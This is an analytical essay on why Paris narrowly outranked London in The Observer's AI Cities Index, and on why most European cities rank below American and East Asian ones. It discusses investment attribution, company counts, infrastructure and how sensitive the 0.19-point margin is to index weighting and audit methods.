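Paris's first place in public investment depends heavily on how The Observer divides national money between cities. Stanford HAI found that California received about $3bn in federal AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024. If The Observer credited all of Bpifrance's €10bn to Paris, Paris would be well ahead of San Francisco, even if San Francisco were credited with California's entire total.

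The index doesn't seem to give every city its country's full total for public investment, since Dubai and Abu Dhabi, both in the United Arab Emirates, have very different scores. This is only weak evidence about France, though, because the two cities belong to separate emirates with their own governments and budgets.

It is reasonable to credit Paris with much of the French money. Mistral is based there, so when Bpifrance buys shares in Mistral, it helps a Paris company hire people and buy computing power. The ministries that choose which projects to support are also in Paris, so start-up founders and laboratory directors can meet officials without leaving the city. Researchers in Paris can use a data centre in Dunkirk remotely. Gulf News' *Two UAE cities rank among the world's top 15 for artificial intelligence* reports that The Observer groups Paris with Abu Dhabi and Seoul as "state-built"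 AI centres, and an index that ignored national governments would leave out what these cities have in common.

The case against crediting investment to Paris is strongest for data centres, because the jobs, construction work and local taxes go to the places that host them. In Béthune, a former mining town in Hauts-de-France, the data centre company Nebius plans to spend more than €8bn converting an old Bridgestone tyre factory. Alliancy describes projects like this as a new way to redevelop industrial regions, so crediting them to Paris would hide one of their main effects. The argument about cables also applies to London, since a British company could rent computing power in Dunkirk.

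Ranking places by the addresses that receive public money can be misleading, because the result can change a lot depending on which kind of payment is counted. In the US, for example, Virginia received $1.09bn in federal AI contracts and similar agreements from 2013 to 2024, more than any other state, but only $297m in grants. Stanford HAI suggests that contracts cluster near the big federal agencies, and notes that the largest contractor has its headquarters in Virginia. Research grants are spread more widely because they follow the locations of universities.

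Money that a city raises or controls itself is much easier to assign to that city. Seoul, for example, plans an AI investment fund of 500 billion won (about $377m), according to The Korea Times. Although the fund is tiny compared with €109bn, it can clearly be credited to Seoul.

The fairest approach would be to credit each investment to the city of the organisation that uses it. Paris would then get credit for Bpifrance's stake in Mistral and for grants to Paris laboratories, but not for a data centre in Dunkirk unless Paris organisations used it. By the same rule, London would lose credit for British money that goes to Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh or elsewhere.

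A small change of this kind could reverse the order of the two cities. If public investment makes up a sixth of the total, losing just 1.2 points on it would put Paris behind London, assuming London's score stayed the same.

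## The innovation and implementation scores where London leads

London beat Paris on both innovation and implementation, which together contain five of the seven sub-pillars. The Observer's press releases don't give either city's score on any of the five, and the clearest rank they give is London's third place worldwide for commercial ecosystem. The Observer ranks San Francisco, Beijing, New York and Shenzhen as the top four for innovation, so at best London came fifth and Paris sixth.

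### Commercial ecosystem

London's clearest win is in commercial ecosystem, where its score was almost twice that of Paris, according to Atlantico. If London scored 30 and Paris 16, for example, and the pillars and the sub-pillars within each were weighted equally, the 14-point difference would add about 1.6 points to London's total score relative to that of Paris. That is eight times the margin by which London lost.

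The ratio is plausible because London has a similar lead in technology as a whole. City AM reported in 2025 that London had around twice as many start-ups backed by venture capital as Paris, and that its technology companies were worth over $300bn more in total.

The Observer names four AI "unicorns" (private start-ups worth more than $1bn) in London. Wayve develops self-driving software for cars. ElevenLabs generates synthetic speech for uses such as audiobooks and dubbing. eChai Ventures' *AI startups in London* describes Nscale as a provider of infrastructure and cloud access to GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models. The fourth, DeepMind, isn't a unicorn because it is a research laboratory owned by Google.

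Calling DeepMind a unicorn is a minor error, but Google's ownership of it could affect the scores. Mistral raises money through funding rounds, which add to private investment in Paris. DeepMind can get its budget from Google, and a count of venture capital would miss that money. London's best-known AI laboratory may therefore add very little to the one pillar that London lost. However, a count of funding rounds would include its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines and raised £464m in March 2025 from investors including Thrive Capital, according to Beauhurst's *London’s Top AI Companies*.

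Foreign companies supply much of Britain's commercial strength in AI. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) found that Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta had added the most to AI revenue and employment in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic are also expanding in London. It seems right for the index to count this activity, since it measures what happens in a city regardless of who owns the companies.

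London's AI companies also lean towards finance. The city has 41.3% of all British AI companies and other AI organisations, according to *Code, capital, and clusters* (2026), a study using data from 2000 to 2024. But it has 74.1% of those that work in financial technology, according to the law firm CMS's *UK AI Growth Beyond London* (2026). A London start-up that sells fraud detection to banks can find many of its customers within a few miles, which is much harder elsewhere in the United Kingdom.

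London has many AI companies, but a few of them raise most of the money. British AI companies raised $9.6bn in the first half of 2026, overwhelmingly in London, and five companies accounted for 84% of it, according to Entrepreneur UK's *UK AI Funding Reaches $9.6 B in H1 2026* (2026). Paris depends more heavily on one company, Mistral, but London's funding total could also fall sharply if a handful of companies raised little in a given year.

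### Whether London has 6,500 AI companies

The Observer says London has more than 6,500 AI companies. It doesn't name a source, and the figure is probably too high for any strict definition of an AI company.

Other counts are far lower. The UK government's study covers the whole country, while The Data City's *The UK’s Top Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hotspots* counts companies city by city. ITPro's *Mayor of London hails capital's AI firms* reports on a 2018 survey of companies with AI at the centre of their business. For Paris, RCR Wireless' *The top 10 smart cities in Europe* (2024) gives a count by ProptechOS, a Swedish property technology company.

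| Count reported by | Area | Year | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITPro | London | 2018 | 758 |
| The Data City | London | Not given | 1,387 |
| RCR Wireless | Paris | 2024 | 532 |
| UK government | United Kingdom | 2024 | 5,862 |
| The Observer | London | 2026 | More than 6,500 |

The official total of AI companies in the entire country in 2024 is lower than The Observer's figure for London alone. If London had 41.3% of that total, it had about 2,400 AI companies. The UK government also found that London, the South East and the East of England together had about 75% of the registered offices, or roughly 4,400. Even if all of those were in London, the city would have been about 2,100 short of The Observer's figure.

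Growth since 2024 could explain part of the difference, because the national count rose by 58% in a single year. London's count would have had to grow by about 64% a year to get from 2,400 in 2024 to 6,500 in 2026. That is possible, but *Code, capital, and clusters* forecasts only 4,651 AI organisations in the whole United Kingdom by 2030. This forecast is lower than the government's count for 2024, so the two must define the sector differently.

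The definition probably matters more than growth. The UK government counts "diversified" companies, which sell AI as part of a broader business, and gives the London Stock Exchange Group as an example. These companies make up 44% of its total. It excludes companies that only use AI developed by others, though it admits that this distinction has become hard to make. It also tightened its criteria because so many companies now mention AI on their websites. A count that included all of them could easily reach 6,500.

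The Observer's figure of 6,500 AI companies for London should not be compared with the 532 for Paris, which would give London 12 times as many. The 2018 survey found that London had twice as many as Paris and Berlin combined, a large lead but far below 12 to one. The Observer would need a count made the same way in all 57 cities to score them, so the 6,500 may not have entered the index.

### Research

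It is less clear which city leads in research. London has DeepMind, as well as University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London, which both have dedicated AI research centres according to Grow London's *Plug into London for AI*. Telos' *AI and the Paris–London rivalry* (2026) lists Inria and the Paris-Saclay, PSL and Sorbonne universities among the Paris region's strengths.

Britain's best AI research is more spread out than France's. The British universities that Telos names as exceptional sources of AI research and talent are Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial and UCL. Only Imperial and UCL are in London, and The Observer scores Oxford and Cambridge as separate cities. The French institutions that Telos names are nearly all in or near Paris. The index's research comparison between London and Paris therefore covers about half of Britain's leading universities and most of France's.

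Paris would lose some of this advantage if The Observer drew the city's boundary tightly. Paris-Saclay's main campus is well outside the city, to the southwest. Inria has centres across France, so a careful count would credit Paris only with the work of researchers based there.

Telos argues that France is weak at turning research into companies. Researchers and universities have little entrepreneurial culture, start-ups struggle to find money to grow, and larger companies often buy them before they reach a critical size. If so, Paris could match London in research and still fall far behind in its commercial ecosystem.

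### Development and Mistral's open models

Within the innovation pillar, Paris has its best chance of beating London in development, which counts open-source models as well as patents and model performance. Hannah Schuller, the researcher on the index, said Paris "ranks highly for its open-source models".

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the model. People can use a closed model only by sending requests to servers run by the developer or a partner.

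Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. Each of these can raise Paris's score both by adding to the city's stock of open models and, if it does well in tests, by improving model performance. An equally capable closed model would help only with performance. Kyutai, a laboratory that develops open-source models, also helps Paris. The telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, the shipping executive Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it in 2023.

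Mistral can therefore help Paris without having the best models in the world. It may be struggling to keep up with the companies that do, since Macron wanted more computing capacity in Europe partly to keep Mistral competitive.

Schuller says France is aiming its open models at European customers who want an alternative to closed American ones. In Britain too, some AI businesses told the UK government's researchers that they worried about depending on foreign cloud services and language models, especially for sensitive work. But interviewees doubted that Britain could afford to develop everything itself, and suggested concentrating on areas where it was already strong.

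London's position in development depends a lot on how The Observer treats DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models. These models are closed, so they would not raise London's open-source score, but they should raise its performance score considerably unless The Observer credits models to the city where the parent company has its headquarters. In that case, California would get the credit and London would lose its strongest entry. The choice hardly affects Mistral, which has its headquarters in Paris.

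Mistral probably raises four of Paris's seven sub-pillar scores. Its funding rounds count towards private investment, Bpifrance's stake towards public investment, the company itself towards the commercial ecosystem, and its models towards development. This makes Paris's fifth place more fragile than London's sixth, because Paris could lose points in all four if an American company bought Mistral and moved its research abroad.

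### Infrastructure

Paris looks strong on digital networks, which are one part of infrastructure. In 2024, ProptechOS scored Paris 91.8 out of 100 for connectivity and infrastructure, compared with 79.9 for London, and reported 5G coverage of 99.9% in Paris. But that score also includes free Wi-Fi hotspots and airports, which don't affect AI model training.

Computing capacity matters much more. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the French National Assembly that AI is closer to heavy industry than people assume, because it turns huge amounts of electricity and capital into tokens, the fragments of text or images that models produce. If he is right, a city's access to power and chips limits how much AI it can supply, however good its programmers are.

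France has an advantage in electricity. Most of its power comes from nuclear plants, and Telos describes it as abundant, largely carbon-free and competitively priced. The grid operator's fast track is for data centres that need 500 to 1,400 megawatts, a demand Telos compares to that of a city of a million people.

Britain's position is less clear. Telos says Britain doesn't face the same limits as Ireland, where data centres use 22% of the country's electricity and threaten the grid's stability. But a country with enough power overall can still have districts with none to spare, because each large data centre also needs a substation and cables that can carry the load. Such local shortages are most likely in a dense city such as London, where data centres compete with homes and offices for land and grid connections.

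The United Kingdom is also attracting money for computing. The UK government counted 51 AI-related investment projects from abroad in 2024, worth more than £15bn in capital. That is about a sixth of the €109bn that Macron announced, although his figure covers pledges made around one summit rather than projects counted over a calendar year.

Timing could be one reason London beat Paris on implementation. The index is supposed to measure "demonstrated" ability, and most of the planned French data centres haven't been built yet. If The Observer counts working computers, Paris's infrastructure score should rise in later editions as the sites open.

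Nuclear power and the fast track are also French advantages more than Parisian ones, since a data centre in Dunkirk benefits from them as much as one near Paris. A London company such as Nscale can put its servers outside the city if power is cheaper there, which would help London's commercial ecosystem score but not necessarily its infrastructure score.

### Operating environment

London's lead on implementation more likely comes from its operating environment score, which includes institutions. Schuller said London was third in the world for the strength of its "commercial ecosystem and institutions". If she meant that London also came third in operating environment, it scored at least 77.9, because fifth-placed Abu Dhabi scored 77.9.

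The older Global AI Index is consistent with this, as it put the United Kingdom 20 points ahead of France on operating environment in 2024. If operating environment and infrastructure count equally in the new index, a 20-point lead for London on the first would outweigh any smaller lead for Paris on the second. The two indexes don't define operating environment in quite the same way, but the new one includes universities, which should help London further.

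The British and French governments both support AI. Britain has an AI Opportunities Action Plan to speed up adoption, improve infrastructure and develop talent. It has also set up AI Growth Zones to encourage data centres, and it leaves most regulation to existing industry regulators. France hosted the 2025 summit and backs AI through Bpifrance and Inria. These policies show no obvious difference between the two cities, and the result may depend on the judgements of The Observer's researchers.

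Much of this sub-pillar depends on national factors. Edinburgh and London share a prime minister and a national AI strategy, so national policy can't explain why one British city scores higher than another. Local institutions can still make a noticeable difference. Abu Dhabi scored well above Dubai, presumably because of its own universities, research centres and emirate-level AI bodies.

### Skilled workers and job postings

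Implementation also depends on people who can use AI. The Korea Times includes human capital in its description of the implementation pillar, although there is no sub-pillar for it. The Observer's evidence for London is that advertisements for permanent jobs "citing AI skills" have more than doubled, presumably from the same six months a year earlier to the latest six months.

The Observer doesn't name the source of this figure. It also doesn't give the number of postings, so the figure shows fast growth but not how large the demand is. A rise from 1,000 postings to 2,100 and a rise from 20,000 to 42,000 would both fit. The Observer gives no figure for Paris, where postings may have grown just as fast. The count also leaves out contractors, though companies in this field often hire specialists for a single project.

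"Citing AI skills" is also a loose test, since it would cover both a machine learning engineer at Wayve and a marketing assistant whose employer wants someone comfortable with a chatbot. As with company websites, part of the growth may only show that more people mention AI. This matters less if the aim is only to measure adoption, because a marketing department that asks for AI skills probably uses AI.

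A direct count of specialists is more useful for comparing the cities. fDi Intelligence, which covers foreign investment, counted 7,624 AI engineers in Paris, second in Europe only to London. Zurich was third with 5,800, despite being far smaller than either. The count adds to the evidence from job postings that London leads in skilled workers, but Mistral and Kyutai can hire from Europe's second-largest pool without asking anyone to move.

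## Why most European cities rank below those in the US and East Asia

Europe has roughly 23 of the 57 cities in the AI Cities Index (40%), the largest share of any region according to The Observer. But it has only two of the top ten, compared with six for East and Southeast Asia and two for the United States.

A random draw of ten of the 57 cities would include four European cities on average, and two or fewer about 14% of the time. Europe's result is therefore poor but not extraordinary.

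American cities rank above most European ones because they attract far more private money, while East Asian cities rank higher because they did better on implementation. Both regions also have cities that beat every European city on innovation.

### Where the other European cities rank

The Observer's press releases name Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh without giving their ranks, and the only city they name in continental Europe is Paris. Gulf News puts Abu Dhabi 11th and Dubai 14th, so at most two of the other 21 European cities can be in the top 14.

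Dealroom's 2026 ranking of technology centres gives a rough idea of which European cities come next. It placed Stockholm 19th in the world, Berlin 22nd and Munich 24th, according to Reuters reporter Paul Sandle. The ranking covers all technology, not only AI, and Munich owes part of its place to defence companies.

The best guide to the rest of Europe is the 2025 Global AI Index. It ranked Germany ninth, but Poland, Slovenia, Lithuania, Portugal and Czechia between 37th and 43rd, according to *Hned za Thajskem, těsně před Bahrajnem*, an article on the Czech technology news site Lupa.cz. The AI Cities Index covers only 36 countries, so if Warsaw, Lisbon or Prague is on the list, it is probably near the bottom.

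A low rank may mean only a small gap in score. In the commercial ecosystem ranking, even 30th place earned just 4.2 points, so two European cities could be 20 places apart and have nearly the same score.

### American cities and private money

San Francisco, New York and San Jose are all in the top five for investment. Stanford HAI counts $285.9bn of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. London's AI companies raised about a fortieth of that amount, and London technology companies of all kinds together raised a sixteenth of it that year.

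The United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, so no European country had more than about 195.

AI receives around 30% of Europe's venture capital, according to Tech.eu, but European investors have much less money to invest in total. A few American companies also raise enormous sums, and two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in San Francisco.

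The figures for 2026 are less complete, but they don't suggest that Europe is catching up. If British AI companies raise as much in the second half of the year as in the first, their total for the year will be about a fifteenth of what the United States attracted in 2025.

Private investment doesn't explain why Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai rank above nearly every European city. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in all of China at $12.4bn in 2025, less than twice London's total. This figure probably understates Chinese spending because it leaves out government guidance funds, which are state-run and invest in companies. The Observer could count these funds as public investment, but only where their details are public.

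Even so, The Observer says East Asia isn't strong in capital. The three Chinese cities must therefore owe their places mostly to innovation and implementation.

### East Asian cities and implementation

The six East and Southeast Asian cities in the overall top ten are also in the top ten for implementation. The Observer's (2026) release on East Asia ranks Seoul first, Tokyo third and Singapore fifth, with Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing also in the top ten, which leaves four places for cities in the rest of the world.

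San Francisco probably has one of them, though the release is inconsistent about it. It praises the city's ability to integrate AI into society, then describes adoption there as "pilot-scale and fragmented".

The Observer credits Asia's lead to government programmes, but its examples don't distinguish Asia from Europe very well. It cites Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0, but Britain also has a national AI plan. It also cites "Japan's METI", which is the country's economy ministry rather than an AI initiative. New laws don't distinguish the regions either, since Stanford HAI lists Italy, Japan and South Korea among the countries that passed national AI laws in 2025.

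Infrastructure seems a better explanation, at least for the smaller European countries. In the 2025 Global AI Index, Czechia did relatively well on talent and on conditions for adopting AI, but worse on infrastructure, which in that index includes computing power, chip manufacturing and energy. Prague could copy Seoul's AI strategy fairly quickly, but it would need decades to build a comparable chip industry.

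The implementation pillar also measures something different from how many people use AI. The Observer says Dubai missed the top ten for implementation, although Stanford HAI reports that 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 61% in Singapore and 28.3% in the United States.

Other publishers disagree about how well European cities put AI to work:

- Counterpoint Research assessed 100 cities in 2026, and London was the only European one in its top 15, according to Gulf News. Seven of the 15 were in East and Southeast Asia.
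- BCG ranked 61 of the world's biggest cities by how they use technology to serve residents and businesses. Awad, Mourtada and colleagues (2026), in *BCG’s Intelligent Cities Index 2026*, put eight European cities in the top 20.

BCG's index covers technology more broadly and measures outcomes as well as strategy and adoption. European cities may do better when a ranking includes how well services already work, whether or not they use much AI.

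### What Seoul has done and what it plans

Seoul is The Observer's main example of good implementation. The city set up the Seoul AI Innovation Committee to support small and medium-sized companies that can't afford their own AI experts or computers. The Korea Times also reports that partnerships between industry and universities give such companies access to powerful computers and technical advice. A parts manufacturer with 40 employees, for example, could test software that spots defects without first buying servers or hiring a machine learning engineer.

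The Korea Times also describes a municipal AI committee that oversees 61 projects in the city's administration. This may be the same committee, although helping small companies is quite different from supervising city services.

The table separates the parts of the programme that The Korea Times describes as already running from those that are still plans.

| Part of Seoul's programme | Stage |
|---|---|
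| Self-driving buses late at night and early in the morning | Running |
| Flood forecasts for 15 main roads | Running |
| AI welfare check-ins for vulnerable or isolated households | Running |
| Computing and expert help for small companies | Running |
| Training for 10,000 AI professionals a year | Planned |
| AI investment fund of 500 billion won | Planned |
| Vouchers for AI tools, workspace and training for young residents | Planned, with money to come from the next city budget |

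The services already running are useful, but their scale is unclear. The Korea Times doesn't say how many passengers take the buses or how many households get the check-ins, and The Observer doesn't say how many small companies the committee has helped. Some of the 61 projects could be very small.

The training plan is more ambitious than the investment fund. Seoul wants to train more AI professionals each year than the 7,624 AI engineers that fDi Intelligence counted in Paris, although "AI professional" is probably a much looser term. The fund is worth about a ninth of what Mistral raised in September 2026 alone, so it would do little to close the capital gap with San Francisco.

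Seoul also benefits from South Korea's chip industry. The Observer counts about 200 semiconductor headquarters in the city, though the two biggest companies it names, Samsung and SK Hynix, each worth more than $1tn, are based outside it. They are best known in AI for memory chips, while Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI processor. The chip industry is an advantage for the Seoul region, but the city government deserves little credit for it.

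The Observer also lists "Seoul's Stargate initiative" among its examples of state-led programmes. Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building data centres. Samsung and the parent group of SK Hynix agreed to join it in October 2025, so companies are at least as important to it as the state.

Much of this account comes from the Seoul city government, which was announcing its own good result. The Korea Times based its article on that announcement and produced it with the help of generative AI. Neither the newspaper nor The Observer's press release cites an independent evaluation of the projects.

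Two other organisations support Seoul's high position. Counterpoint ranked it second in the world. Oxford Insights' *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026), a press release from a British advisory firm, calls Seoul a "Strategic City", meaning one where AI is central to government and economic planning. But Oxford Insights worked with the same two Abu Dhabi universities as The Observer, so its study isn't fully independent. The study also found that cities have no shared framework for comparing their readiness for AI.

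### Models and research

American and Chinese cities took the top four places for innovation, which fits the two countries' output of AI models. The Observer reports that the United States produced 50 frontier models in 2025 and China produced 30, double its total from the year before.

The press release gives no figure for Europe, but the 2025 edition of Stanford's report counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and only three from all of Europe.

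China is also strong in other areas that the innovation pillar covers. Stanford HAI finds that it leads the world in AI publications, citations and patents, though American patents have more influence on later work. Two of China's best-known AI companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are based in Hangzhou, which is not one of the country's three cities in the top ten.

Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per capita. But Europe is falling behind in open-source software. Countries outside Europe and the United States now contribute more to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, than Europe does.

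The Observer adds that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed to 2.7%, from as much as 31.6% in 2023. The 2.7% figure, from Stanford HAI, is the lead of Anthropic's best model in March 2026, so it was seven months old when the press release came out. The 31.6% figure seems to come from a single coding test, HumanEval, which showed the widest gap of four tests in Stanford's 2025 report. If so, the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

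Companies in both countries have released much stronger models since March. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. The previous record, also set by an American model, was 169. At the average rate of improvement since September 2024, a five-point gain would take about four months.

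The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. By early December it was the best model anyone could download, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best Chinese open models were still some months behind the strongest American models. Alibaba claims that its closed model Qwen4-Max, launched in November, rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

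A lead measured in months is probably more useful here than a percentage, because when two models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores are close even if one is much better at harder work.

### Europe's many smaller centres

A more favourable reading of Europe's result is that much of its strength is in small and medium-sized cities, which each score low in an index that ranks cities by total activity. ASML, one of the most important companies in the AI supply chain, has its headquarters in Veldhoven, a small Dutch town near Eindhoven, so it does little for Amsterdam's score.

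Oxford Economics' *The cities in Europe primed for the AI revolution* ranks the Nordic countries and north-western Europe highest for AI readiness. Manufacturing centres such as Munich and Stuttgart also do well. In southern and eastern Europe, AI activity is mostly in a few capitals, such as Madrid and Lisbon.

The best evidence for this is Density Leaders, a ranking Dealroom publishes alongside its main one. It measures start-ups, company value, unicorns and links to universities relative to population. Europe has 45 of the top 100 places and North America has 40. Cambridge ranks third in the world, behind the San Francisco Bay Area and Boston. Munich ranks fifth within Europe (Heppel, 2026, *Munich narrowly misses top 3 in Global Tech Ecosystem Index*).

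Total and per-capita counts can rank the same places in opposite orders. Suppose a city of 10 million people has 2,000 AI companies and a university town of 150,000 has 90. The city has about 22 times as many companies in total, but the town has 600 per million residents and the city has 200.

The total number of companies is more useful to an engineer who wants a wide choice of employers, or to an investor who wants to meet many founders in a week. The number per person is better for judging how well a place turns its people and universities into companies, but it is easier to distort in a small town. Ten new companies would add about 67 per million residents in a town of 150,000, but only one per million in a city of 10 million.

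Ranking by totals also disadvantages some cities outside Europe. Boston is second in the world on Dealroom's per-person measure but finished below Dubai in the AI Cities Index.

Dealroom counts 45 dense technology centres in Europe and 40 in North America, but Europe has fewer per person. Europe has about 745 million people and the United States and Canada together have about 385 million, so Europe has six centres for every 100 million people and North America has about ten. Dealroom's ranking also covers all technology, so a city can do well in it without much AI.

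If European cities rank lower only because Europe's AI activity is spread across many smaller centres, the gap should disappear when its cities and countries are added together. The Observer's 2025 Global AI Index did something close to this by scoring the European Union as a whole. The EU got 49 points, against 100 for the United States and 74 for China, according to Lupa.cz. It has about a third more people than the United States but got less than half the score. Adding the United Kingdom, the highest-ranked European country, would raise Europe's score, but probably not to the US level. The number of smaller centres therefore explains only part of Europe's weak result.

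### How the choice of cities affects Europe's 40%

European cities make up 40% of the list but only 20% of the top ten, a contrast that depends heavily on which cities The Observer chose. Europe has about 9% of the world's population, so 40% is a very large share. One likely reason is that Europe has more than 40 countries, many of them small and rich. An index meant to include each country's main AI centre will contain many European capitals but only a few cities each from the United States and China.

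If The Observer had left out the 13 lowest-ranked European cities, Europe would have had ten of the remaining 44 cities, or 23%, and probably the same two places in the top ten. Its share of the list would then have nearly matched its share of the top ten, even though no European city would have been any better at AI.

The four British entries show how much discretion The Observer had in choosing cities. It lists both Oxford and Cambridge, which each have fewer than 200,000 residents, but no French city besides Paris. Adding Grenoble and Toulouse, which have large research institutes, would have raised Europe's share of the list to about 42%, but Europe would have looked slightly worse unless one of them reached the top ten.

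## How much a lead of 0.19 points can show

Atlantico argues that Paris's lead has more to do with "l'épaisseur du trait" than with a victory. The phrase means the thickness of the pencil line, and French speakers use it for differences too small to matter. The argument opens Atlantico's article with the economist Julien Pillot, who studies the technology industry at the French business school Inseec.

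Atlantico also objects that the two cities aren't competing in the same contest. Paris has public support, Mistral and low-carbon electricity, while London has its commercial ecosystem. Atlantico questions whether The Observer needed to rank them.

Hannah Schuller, The Observer's researcher, also calls the cities "almost neck and neck". In The Observer's press release, she says that Paris's lead "is slight" and that the two have "very different profiles". The headline of the same press release, in which Paris "outpaces" London, suggests a larger lead.

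The headline can be defended because Paris did get the higher score, but a slightly different weighting could have put London first. Nobody has agreed how much a euro of public investment should count against a patent, so The Observer had to decide.

### How small a change would put London ahead

Atlantico's two complaints are much stronger together than apart. Paris's 0.19-point lead is fragile because each city is ahead on different pillars, so changing the weights could reverse it. If Paris had beaten London by 0.19 points on every pillar, the gap would be just as thin, but no choice of weights could reverse it.

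Suppose Paris leads by D points on investment and trails by E points on innovation. Moving a share δ of the total weight from investment to innovation costs Paris δD, because its strength now counts for less. It costs another δE, because its weakness counts for more. So:

Paris's new lead = 0.19 − δ(D + E)

London moves ahead once δ is larger than 0.19 / (D + E).

The press releases don't give the values of D and E. With invented gaps of 20 and 10 points, the threshold is 0.19 / 30, or about 0.6 percentage points of weight. If each pillar started with a third of the total, crossing that threshold would only require investment to fall from 33.3% to just under 32.7% and innovation to rise to about 34%, a difference too small for any panel of experts to determine which weights are right.

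Smaller gaps would make the lead harder to reverse. If D and E added up to 5 points, reversing the order would take a shift of 3.8 percentage points. The gap on public investment may be large. Paris came first in that sub-pillar, and fourth-placed Dubai was 27.5 points ahead of Abu Dhabi in sixth. If London finished below Abu Dhabi, Paris led London by more than 27.5 points there. London may have made up part of that gap on private investment.

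The next table applies five methods to one set of invented pillar scores. Paris gets 60 for investment, 30 for innovation and 60.57 for implementation, and London gets 40, 40 and 70. With equal weights, Paris leads by 0.19 points, as it does in the real index.

| Method | Paris | London | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pillar weights | 50.19 | 50.00 | Paris |
| One percentage point of weight moved from innovation to investment | 50.49 | 50.00 | Paris |
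| One percentage point of weight moved from investment to innovation | 49.89 | 50.00 | London |
| Equal weights for all seven sub-pillars | 47.31 | 48.57 | London |
| Geometric average of the pillars | 47.77 | 48.20 | London |

A geometric average is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, rather than their sum divided by three. Uneven scores lower it, so Paris loses more than London because of its 30 in innovation. That outcome depends on the invented scores. If Paris had 60, 50 and 50.57 and London had 40, 60 and 60, Paris would still lead by 0.19 points under equal weights, and it would also lead on the geometric average.

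The table isn't evidence that London deserved fifth place, because moving one percentage point of weight towards investment more than doubles Paris's lead, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one direction to the other.

The result for seven equal sub-pillars is more general than the others. Suppose The Observer weighted the three pillars equally, and the sub-pillars equally within each pillar. Paris's lead on investment must then be E + F + 0.57, where F is London's lead on implementation. Giving all seven sub-pillars the same weight instead would change Paris's overall lead to:

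(2D − 3E − 2F) / 7 = (1.14 − E) / 7

F drops out, so London would go ahead if it led on innovation by more than 1.14 points. It could easily have done so, given its result for commercial ecosystem, though Paris's open models may have narrowed the gap. However, The Observer may already weight all seven sub-pillars equally, in which case switching to equal weights for the pillars would increase Paris's lead.

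Small changes in the data could matter as much as the weights. If all 50 indicators counted equally, each would supply 2% of the total, and a change of 9.5 points on one indicator's 100-point scale would cancel Paris's lead. Judgements made during the fieldwork could have the same effect. If a researcher graded each city's AI strategy from 0 to 5, one grade would be worth 20 points on that scale, or 0.4 points in the total, about twice Paris's lead.

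London overtook Paris in Dealroom's 2026 ranking of technology centres, but Tech.eu notes that Dealroom had begun to count more factors, so the two years' rankings aren't directly comparable.

### How auditors test a ranking

Auditors of composite indexes recalculate the ranking many times with different but reasonable choices and report how far each rank moves. They may vary the weights, the normalisation, the treatment of missing data or the type of average. Readers get a range, such as "between fourth and seventh", as well as a single rank.

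The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, does this for index makers on request. It has audited the Global Innovation Index 15 years in a row. For the 2025 edition, Lagüera González and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations, each with a random combination of choices.

The Global Innovation Index has two halves. Five "input" pillars cover the conditions for innovation, such as institutions and infrastructure, and two "output" pillars cover its results. The auditors always gave the two halves equal weight but varied the weights within each.

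| Choice | Published index | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each input pillar within its half | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Weight of each output pillar within its half | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Missing data | Left blank | Left blank, or estimated by one of two statistical methods |
| Type of average | Arithmetic | Arithmetic or geometric |

One of the two methods for missing data fills an economy's gap with the average for the economies that most resemble it on other indicators. Leaving a gap blank also amounts to a guess, because the remaining indicators in the group then determine the score, as if the missing one equalled their average.

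For each of the 139 economies, the auditors reported the median rank and the range that covered 90% of the simulations. The range was less than ten places wide for 85 economies and more than 20 places wide for seven, including Brunei, which the index ranked 88th and whose range was 33 places wide. Every published rank fell within its range, and 73% were fewer than three places from the median. Lagüera González and colleagues concluded that the ranking was reliable for most economies.

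That is a good result, but 54 economies still had a range of ten places or more. A one-place difference between neighbours can therefore mean very little, even in an index that passed its audit.

Much of the uncertainty came from missing data. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had a range of over 20 places. That number fell after the index makers began to exclude countries with too many gaps. Missing data is a concern for any ranking of cities, where gaps are probably more common.

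The audit lists normalisation among the choices that directly affect the scores but doesn't vary it, so the true ranges are probably somewhat wider than it reports. Normalisation could matter more in the AI Cities Index, where a few very high values seem to compress most cities' scores near the bottom of some sub-pillars.

The auditors also checked whether each indicator affects the ranking. Two of the 78, foreign direct investment and growth in labour productivity, had almost no influence. A third indicator, which gives countries higher scores for having a young population, was strongly negatively correlated with the overall index (−0.76). The auditors advised removing it from the core and keeping it as background information. An indicator with little effect on a ranking as a whole can still decide the order of two places with nearly identical totals.

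### Testing Paris against London

To compare two cities, it is better to count how often each one finishes ahead in the simulations than to look at their ranges of ranks. The ranges can overlap even when one city finishes ahead every time, because many changes move both cities up or down together.

The invented scores can illustrate such a count. If investment's weight were equally likely to be any value within ten percentage points of a third, and the other two pillars shared the rest equally, Paris would finish ahead about 53% of the time. The Joint Research Centre also let its weights move by up to ten points within each half. The percentage would be higher if the gaps between the cities on each pillar were smaller.

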